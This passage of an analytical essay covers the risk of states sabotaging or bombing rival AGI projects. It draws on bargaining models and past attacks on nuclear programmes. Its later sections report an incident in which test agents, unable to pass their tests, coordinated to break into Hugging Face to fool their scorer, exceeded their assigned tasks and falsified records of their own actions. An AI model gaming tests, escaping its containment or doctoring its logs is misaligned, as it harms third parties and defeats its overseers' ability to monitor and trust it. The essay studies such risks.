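In the comparison between sabotage and leaving the rival alone, the rising state does nothing to protect itself. If it expected sabotage, it would have good reason to pay the declining state to hold back. With a fall of 0.3, the declining state would gain 0.031 from sabotage and the rising state would lose 0.081, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off than sabotage would.

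The declining state could take the money and sabotage the project anyway. A payment today prevents a war, because a state that starts a war gives up the bargain openly. It doesn't prevent secret sabotage, which benefits the saboteur just as much after the payment as before. The rising state could instead offer to pay once its project was safely finished, but by then it would be strong and have little reason to pay. Both states therefore have a commitment problem, and a bargain against sabotage needs either a way to find out who did the damage or a change to the project itself. If the rising state could show that it had limited its project so that its rival would lose only 0.18, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. But limits like this are hard to prove, as most promises of restraint are.

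Bargaining can prevent war up to the threshold of 0.46 only if the rising state can hand over everything in dispute. If it can hand over only 80%, perhaps because its public would not accept more or because private companies own the rest, the threshold drops to 0.23. A fall of 0.3 then leads to war, even though both states would prefer the bargain if they could make it.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller groups the ways of averting attacks on AGI projects into three kinds. A state can protect its project, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance and rewards. In the example, protection lowers *q*, a believable threat raises *k*, and reassurance makes peace look better to the state that fears decline. Threats are the least reliable of the three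 against sabotage, because a state can't retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked it.

### How leaders' beliefs affect the risk

None of this shows how likely an attack on a real AI project is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI. They considered three scenarios in which the pressure to act might lead to war and examined the politics of an AGI race, assuming that rapid technical progress continues.

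The study concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a preventive war is more likely if a state already has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it than if a state wants to stop someone else from getting one. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

This may be surprising, because most warnings are about a desperate laggard. The worked example suggests one explanation. If AGI gave its owner a 90% chance of winning a war, the owner would attack to avoid a fall of only 0.12. A state with a 40% chance would never attack if its rival offered it everything today, because war would be worth only 0.66 to it. If the shift were permanent, even the weaker state might attack, but its threshold would still be much higher than the owner's, at 0.07 compared with 0.01. The owner of AGI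 would also know that the technology worked, while a laggard would have to act on a forecast.

A leader decides whether to attack based on an estimate of Δ, which may be wrong. On whether the race will make war more likely, the newsletter Import AI says "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It adds that an adviser who convinces a government that AI will change the world may make an attack on a foreign project more likely. The newsletter doesn't consider it a conclusive reply that leaving leaders uninformed would be worse. Rendall and colleagues see a similar trade-off in complacency about superintelligence, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

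RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* describes how uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. According to the paper, the periods just before and after AGI appears could both be tense.

The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains conflicting views on how large a shift in power AGI could cause. Fearon doubts that it would give a state a decisive lead, partly because disarming a nuclear power would be difficult when nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. A state with nuclear weapons would therefore remain too dangerous to invade, however far behind it fell in other respects. This limits what it could lose if a rival succeeded, and so limits its reason to attack the rival's project.

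Mueller in effect replies that a government might still attack if it wrongly expected a rival to gain the ability to disarm it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also warns that a state would feel a strong need to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Fearon's argument would prevent such an attack only if leaders accepted it during a crisis, when their intelligence agencies might be telling them something else.

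The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She argues that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Such a race could reduce misjudgements caused by private information, but it would not ease the commitment problem and might worsen it by packing the same shift in power into less time. Openness seems the better half of her proposal, though it would also let a determined attacker see when to act.

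### Reasons to doubt that states would attack

Rendall and colleagues accept that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI.

Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief protects against preventive war, but it may not last long. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though a leader can believe AI will decide economic and military competition without believing in superintelligence.

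An attack might also fail. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues disagree. In the worked example with a fall of 0.3, sabotage is not worthwhile if its chance of success is below about 19%. Destroying data centres would be a surer way to reduce a rival's computing power, but the rival would keep its researchers and any copies of its software stored elsewhere.

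The strongest reason to doubt that the United States or China would go to war over the other's AI project is that both have nuclear weapons. They are the two countries at the forefront of AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. A data centre doesn't look like a missile site, and many of its uses are harmless. The likely cost of a war matters even more, because a nuclear war could cost far more than the whole prize. In the two-period example, a cost above 0.14 is enough to prevent war, however large the coming shift in power, if the rival offers everything today.

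Rendall and colleagues reply that states have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state might do so again if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. The two-period example understates this motive. If the loss would be total and permanent, war would be better for the declining state than accepting an offer of everything today, unless the war cost it half the value of the entire future prize. A leader who believed this might accept a very high risk.

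The Cuban Missile Crisis is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state will risk war over an unwelcome shift in power, but weaker evidence that it will attack. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States could confirm that the Soviet Union was dismantling the missile sites by photographing them from aircraft. A government that demanded an end to a rival's AI project would find it much harder to check whether the rival had complied.

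War could also start without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The race might lead both governments to value the island more and to fight over it.

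### A proposal to plan for intervention

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which discusses these attacks openly. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the report on the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists. The report takes no position on whether this will happen, and describes its method as informed speculation. It considers four phases of the rivalry: both states pursue AGI, one comes close to it, one has it, and finally both have it.

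One way a state that falls behind could respond is to try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, Stokes writes, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He thinks such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His reason, according to the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* from Dir.bg, is that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war.

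States have tolerated many cyberattacks that did limited damage, but a government might react very differently to one that it thought would deprive it of the most important technology of the century. Past tolerance may therefore be a poor guide to how a government would respond, especially if the sabotage is very effective.

Stokes's last option is to destroy data centres with missiles or bombs. He calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate, and says it would cross a threshold the United States and China have not crossed before. Dir.bg reports his view that policymakers should think about such situations in advance and study the technology as their predecessors studied nuclear weapons. Dir.bg also notes that the report does not work out how China would probably respond to the bombing of its data centres. Without an estimate of that response, a government cannot tell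 whether a strike would be worthwhile, because most of the downside would come from what happened afterwards.

TechRadar's headline goes further than Stokes's recommendations. On intervention, CNAS recommends only a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. Its other recommendations include opening diplomatic channels with China about AI, tracking the resources that go into AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Successful theft would reduce the shift in power without destroying anything, so it might remove much of the motive for an attack, but it would also give a second state a dangerous technology.

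The report also gives reasons for restraint. It argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. If so, the balance of power would change more slowly than in the most alarming forecasts, leaving more time to bargain. The report also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in China, but is not the guiding aim of developers there as it is in Silicon Valley. It warns that the four phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI appears. A state might then attack a project that was nowhere near success, or wait until an attack was useless.

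The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded angrily in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which describes talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism and stresses that both countries are nuclear powers. It objects in particular to the idea of a "preemptive strike", although an attack to stop China from acquiring AGI would normally be called preventive. It also emphasises CNAS's links to the American government and suggests that the report's ideas could become official policy. If Chinese officials share that suspicion, even an exercise meant only to explore the options could give them a reason to hide their data centres, guard them more heavily, or plan attacks on American ones.

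## What past attacks on rival programmes achieved

No government is known to have attacked an AI project to stop it from succeeding. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on countries that had no nuclear weapons, and several more that governments planned and then abandoned. Most of the attackers wanted to gain time, but how much they gained is often hard to say because it depends on how close the target was to a bomb and what it did after the attack.

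### Norwegian heavy water, 1942 to 1944

German scientists had chosen heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, for the reactor they hoped to build. Their only large source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. The Allies feared that Germany was ahead of them in developing an atomic bomb and believed this plant was the German programme's main bottleneck.

British commandos tried to reach the German-controlled heavy water plant in Norway in 1942 and failed. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got in and wrecked the equipment that made the heavy water, but the Germans had it running again within months. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, and Fuhrmann says the raid set production back by a few months. Germany then tried to move its heavy water out of Norway, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

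The Allies had overestimated the danger. In 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the project had shrunk to research on reactors. The scientists' last experiment, in the spring of 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction, partly because they had too little uranium and heavy water, so the attacks probably delayed a German reactor. But Germany had built none of the plants needed to turn a reactor's output into a weapon. Even without the attacks, it would almost certainly not have had a bomb before it lost the war.

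The raids were still a reasonable precaution. The Allies knew little about the German programme, and because they were already in an all-out war with Germany, they had little reason to fear escalation. A peacetime attacker with equally poor information would be taking a much greater risk.

### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and Israel would have been lost.

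Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts the widespread view that the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The reactor was also under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, which should have made it difficult for Iraq to use it for weapons.

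Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the Osirak raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed before, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons.

Whether Israel gained from the raid depends on what Iraq would have done without it. If Saddam Hussein was going to seek a bomb anyway, the raid destroyed his most important facility and made him start again by a harder route. If he would have been content with a reactor under inspection, Israel provoked the programme it feared. The finding that no weapons programme existed in 1981 makes the second possibility more likely than Begin's account allows, but Iraq might still have started one later, when it had a working reactor and more trained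 staff.

The new programme's secrecy also made it harder to attack. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, some escaped damage because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in that war and years of inspections.

The raid did not lead to a wider war. Iraq was already fighting Iran and didn't strike back at the time. Libya hoped to bomb Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in reply, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but none came close.

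Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 more clearly succeeded. North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor, which was not yet operating. After the raid, Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and did not retaliate. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Like Iraq in 1981, Syria had one main facility and was not on the verge of building a weapon.

### Stuxnet

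Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that American officials hoped the sabotage would slow Iran's nuclear programme and persuade Israel not to bomb the country.

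In December 2010 David Albright and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them. Sanger reported that officials in the Obama administration thought they had gained 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. Both could be partly right, because Iran might have expanded faster without having to find out why its machines were breaking, though nobody outside Iran can observe how fast that would have been.

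Jon Lindsay, one of the sceptics, argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyberattacks like Stuxnet are so complex that they mainly help strong states against weaker ones, and then only marginally. He also argued that they are most attractive when deterrence is working, since they let a state do some damage without starting a war. This limits what they can achieve, because an attacker that wants to stay hidden or avoid provoking a war cannot destroy everything at once.

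Stuxnet did not deter Iran from building more centrifuges. By 2025 Iran had about 22,000 installed, including 14,700 of more advanced types, according to an estimate by the Institute that Iran International reported. Stuxnet also did not lead to open war. American officials blamed Iran for attacks on the websites of American banks in 2012, which may have been a response to Stuxnet, economic sanctions or both.

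### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months if it decided to, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. They also believed Iran had stopped work on a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts suspected it had secretly continued parts of that work.

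The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Early estimates of how far it had set back Iran's programme varied widely. A classified US Defense Intelligence Agency report put the delay at "maybe a few months", with low confidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Albright, in *Post-Attack Assessment of Israeli and U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities*, concluded that they had effectively destroyed Iran's ability to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and that Iran would take a long time to recover.

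The 2025 strikes disabled every Iranian enrichment plant known to be running, whereas Stuxnet may have destroyed a ninth of the centrifuges at one plant. Yet American agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, only about six months longer than before the strikes. The gain was modest because Iran had already done much of the enrichment, and the uranium may have survived. Iran had produced about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% suitable for weapons. The IAEA says that this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

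The six months are the extra time Iran would need to build a bomb, counted from whenever it decided to build one. In May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, the American estimate of the total time Iran would need was still nine months to a year. Iran may have rebuilt little, or the agencies may no longer have been able to see what it had rebuilt.

Iran responded by keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 it still could not verify where the enriched uranium was or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. On 12 June 2025 Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about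 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reports that the agency has not seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is.

Iran also seems to be moving its work deeper underground. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Satellite images show that construction there accelerated sharply in 2026, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026), and experts believe the site could withstand powerful bunker-busting bombs. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* reports a second buried complex, at Behjatabad, though nobody outside Iran has established its purpose.

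The conflict also escalated. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the American government gave the nuclear programme as a main reason. The two sides agreed to a truce in April, but Iran had choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. American strikes were continuing in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies judged them unlikely to soften Iran's position that month. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported that in September the agencies thought Iran was determined to fight on and was considering a major escalation. By November the war was deadlocked.

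Supporters of the strikes can reply that the intelligence estimates understate the damage. American attacks have weakened the air defences that would protect a rush to build a bomb. Israel has also killed leading nuclear scientists, which Albright thinks makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters. If Iran never builds a weapon, these losses may be part of the reason. On the evidence so far, though, the attacks set back an enrichment programme that inspectors could measure and left behind a stockpile that nobody can find. The 2026 war also suggests that even the attackers did not think the first campaign had solved the problem.

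### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

In the early 1960s President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would soon have a nuclear bomb. His officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. Kennedy's envoy raised the matter in Moscow in July 1963, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was unwilling to discuss joint action. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify action that would do great political harm or carry high military risks. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

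The consequences of China getting the bomb were less terrible than Kennedy had feared. China did not use it, and within a decade was working with the United States against the Soviet Union. This doesn't prove that the United States was right not to attack, because its officials could not have known how things would turn out. But an attack would have risked war with China to prevent a danger that the United States turned out to be able to tolerate.

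India and Pakistan offer a closer parallel to two rival projects. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, according to Fuhrmann. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear installations during a crisis in 1984. Each country therefore had something to lose if such attacks became acceptable. In 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, although they remained enemies and both later tested nuclear weapons.

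### When states attack, and with what effect

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known occasion between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, rather than only a few famous cases. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, almost three times its standard error of 1.006. An independent team got the same result when it reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but not the choices behind the data, which include few actual attacks.

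Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's account of individual cases, in which India hesitated to attack Kahuta because it feared condemnation, and the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. Both can be true if such fears sometimes prevent an attack but don't predict attacks in general, where the strength of the perceived threat matters more.

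The statistical finding is weak evidence about the United States and China, because the study mainly covers targets without nuclear weapons, which could retaliate only by conventional means.

The two political scientists then compared the results of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but not by much. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb. But an early attack has the weakest legal justification and depends on the least reliable forecasts. By the time the danger is clear, the target may have too many sites, or too much finished material, for an attack to achieve much.

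### Data centres in the Gulf, March 2026

Iran's drone attacks of 1 March 2026 are the nearest precedent for an attack on the physical equipment that AI depends on. Drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and a drone that came down near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from the fire suppression systems.

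AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which the system was not designed to withstand, and computing, storage and database services failed. Payment firms, the ride and delivery service Careem and several large banks in the Emirates reported disruptions. Amazon expected repairs to take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

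Iran's attacks on the Amazon data centers came amid a barrage of drones and missiles against Gulf states, launched in response to the American and Israeli strikes that had killed Iran's supreme leader the day before, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Iran was not trying to halt a rival's AI project. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted work for the American military there. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) points out that some of the US military's work on AWS involves Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is not known whether the attacks affected any military computing.

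Cheap drones can disable a data centre without destroying its processors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the cooling equipment can take a site fully offline. The Gulf attacks don't show how much an AI project would lose. A day's outage is serious for a bank because its services are urgent, but a project training an AI system could resume from saved copies once it found other computers. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that is part of Stargate, a group of very large AI sites, but Help Net Security reported that Iran had not carried out the threat.

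### How much the record can tell

States tend to attack targets that look easy. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one crucial facility and little ability to hit back. Governments have held back from attacking some of the most dangerous targets, such as China. Iran had many facilities, and Fuhrmann warned before the 2025 strikes that this would make an attack much less likely to succeed. The average result of past attacks therefore probably overstates how well an attack on a large, well-defended programme would work.

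No completed attack has hit the nuclear programme of a state that had nuclear weapons. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, but neither had a bomb and they were already at war. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor but missed. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a few weapons, but did not. The calm that followed the Osirak raid is therefore almost no evidence of what the United States or China would do if the other bombed its data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the effectiveness of sabotage against AI projects, and the escalation it might cause, among the questions that still need research.

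Secrecy also biases the record. Operations that damaged a rival's programme are missing if neither side ever disclosed them, and so are operations that failed before anyone noticed. Nobody can tell which are more common, so sabotage might work better or worse than the known cases suggest.

Destroying an AI project's data centres might achieve less than destroying a nuclear reactor did, since copies of the software could survive elsewhere. But a six-month delay, which matters little to a target in no hurry, could decide a close race between two AI projects. That would make an attack more tempting and give its victim a stronger reason to retaliate quickly.

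## How sabotage between projects could end in catastrophe

An attack that only delayed an AI project by six months could still lead to catastrophe through the responses of the victim and of other projects that fear being attacked. These projects may hide their work, skimp on tests, blame the wrong party, or retaliate against a target much larger than a laboratory. Nobody has yet observed sabotage between AI projects leading to disaster, so the evidence comes from models, simulated crises, and a July 2026 incident that involved no saboteur.

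### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says in its technical report that the attack was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests.

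OpenAI let in investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the trouble to tests that were unintentionally impossible to pass. Agents stuck on these tests looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

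The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's system and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day that this activity was probably connected to the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

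There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI repaired the service over two days and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began to exploit a different flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

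### Secrecy and fewer outside checks

A project that fears infiltration has good reason to let fewer people see its work. It can stop publishing, turn away visitors, and divide the work so that few employees understand all of it. But some of the people it shuts out might have noticed a dangerous fault.

Suppose two laboratories are building similar systems with the same hidden fault, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking it. If they search independently and share what they find, the fault survives only if both overlook it, which happens 9% of the time. If they share nothing, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them launches a system with the fault.

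The OpenAI investigation shows how secrecy limits outside checks even when a developer cooperates. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. The investigators praised the access they received and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

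METR wants future investigations to go further and trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and investigators would need deep access. A laboratory would find it much harder to agree to such an investigation if it suspected a foreign power of recruiting spies.

Secrecy also makes it harder to reassure a rival. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to show restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its companies are doing cannot prove that it is holding back. If each state doubts that the other will become transparent, both may stay opaque even though they would prefer mutual restraint. Fear of sabotage probably makes this worse, because the records that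 would reassure a rival could also help it choose a target.

But a project can guard its work without hiding it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI planned tighter network controls, stronger confinement of its agents and more monitoring, which would obstruct a human intruder as well as an escaping AI system. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to reduce the risk of aggression and escalation. A project that can recover quickly is a less rewarding target. A project that takes these measures can still publish its safety findings or admit inspectors under supervision.

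The weakest step in this route is the claim that fear of sabotage is what will make laboratories secretive. Commercial rivalry already gives them reason to keep secrets, as the limit on quotations shows, and it is unclear how much more they would hide if they also feared attack.

### A product that works but is less safe

Sabotage is a greater risk when a project still finishes a working product but loses some of the effort or evidence that would have made it safe. If the project never finishes, sabotage cannot make its product dangerous.

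Sabotage may reduce a project's testing time even if it damages a different part of the project. Suppose a project has planned four months of testing, and each month testers find half of the dangerous faults that remain. About 6% would be left at launch. If dealing with the sabotage uses up three of those months and the launch date stays the same, 50% would be left, eight times as many. Postponing the launch by three months would avoid this loss of safety. However, a project is less likely to postpone when a rival is close, and sabotage against a leader narrows the lead that allowed it to be careful.

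Tampering can do harm even if the project keeps to its schedule. For example, a system might have a 20% chance of having a dangerous fault, and developers might use a test that detects such a fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.4%. If a saboteur has reduced the test's detection rate to 50%, that chance is 11%, but the developers still think it is 2.4%. They may then release the system more widely, or with fewer safeguards, than if they had never tested it.

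The OpenAI agents' behavior is some evidence that a developer's safety records can be false. The agents looked for ways to alter or delete the records of their own actions, and some made it appear that they had run a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. A human saboteur could in principle corrupt the same kind of evidence, but there is no public case of one doing so to an AI project.

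A saboteur usually has reason to avoid this kind of damage, because it would also suffer from a disaster. It might try to delay the rival's work without affecting the safety tests, but it may not understand the rival's system well enough to know what the damage will affect. A sudden breakdown also attracts more investigation than slightly worse performance, so trying to avoid discovery may cause a saboteur to choose damage that lasts until launch.

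It is easier to show how much the victim's response matters than to show what that response would be. OpenAI's quick repair in early July left a way out for its agents, but there is no evidence that a rival's progress made OpenAI hurry. The experiments described earlier only weakly support the idea that people take more risks when they fall behind. A sabotaged government or company might also slow down and check everything.

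### When an accident looks like an attack

After a serious failure, a project has to decide whether it was an accident, and its answer will depend partly on what it already believed about its rivals.

Suppose investigators think there is a 5% chance that a rival has sabotaged their system. They expect a particular failure 50% of the time if the system was sabotaged, and 10% of the time from ordinary faults if it was not. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve sabotage, and 25 of those would fail this way. The other 950 would produce 95 accidental failures. Sabotage would therefore be involved in 25 of the 120 failures, or about 21%.

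With a starting suspicion of 30%, sabotage would explain 150 failures out of 220, or about 68%. The failure is equally strong evidence in both cases because it multiplies the odds of sabotage by five. But the less suspicious government would probably look for a fault in its own laboratory, while the more suspicious one might start to consider retaliation.

The table shows how further evidence would change these figures. It assumes that an investigation would find traces of sabotage 60% of the time if sabotage had occurred, and would never find false traces. It also assumes that two accidental failures would have unrelated causes.

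| Suspicion before the failure | After one failure | After one failure and an investigation that finds no traces | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 68% | 46% | 91% |

A careful investigation helps, but the more suspicious government would still put the chance of sabotage at nearly 50%. After two failures, even the trusting government would put it above 50%. If both failures had the same ordinary cause, such as a faulty component, treating them as separate evidence would greatly exaggerate the case against the rival.

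A government could also misjudge how often accidents happen. If a project has been cutting precautions, ordinary faults might cause the failure 30% of the time instead of 10%. Officials who initially put the chance of sabotage at 30% should then raise their estimate only to 42%, not 68%. But if the laboratory hid the cuts from its own government, officials could still arrive at 68% and have a false reason to blame someone else.

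A project could also mistake sabotage for an accident. If the probability of sabotage were 21%, the project would reasonably treat the failure as an accident, but it would be wrong about one time in five. It might then repair the visible fault and leave a saboteur free to do more damage.

Simulated crises suggest that officials would struggle to find the culprit in time. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which players, including former American officials, faced a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack apart soon enough to act. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a related exercise about a cyberattack by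 AI systems outside human control. Identifying who or what was responsible was again a central need.

Slow attribution can help if it makes officials wait before responding. In wargames run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, doubt about the attacker slowed players' responses, although some would have retaliated without being certain. CSIS (2025) reports that participants gave mixed answers when asked at the end of each game whether they were at war. In one scenario, intelligence agencies had identified Iran's Revolutionary Guards as the attacker with high confidence, but this evidently did not settle what the attack meant.

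Distrust already affects how each side reads the other's words. Jacob Stokes of CNAS described his report on AGI as an attempt to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications". Global Times called this a frank admission that influencing policy had been the aim from the start. Most policy researchers could describe their work that way, but a suspicious reader can take such a description as evidence of a plan to attack.

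### How hostile states might read the Hugging Face case

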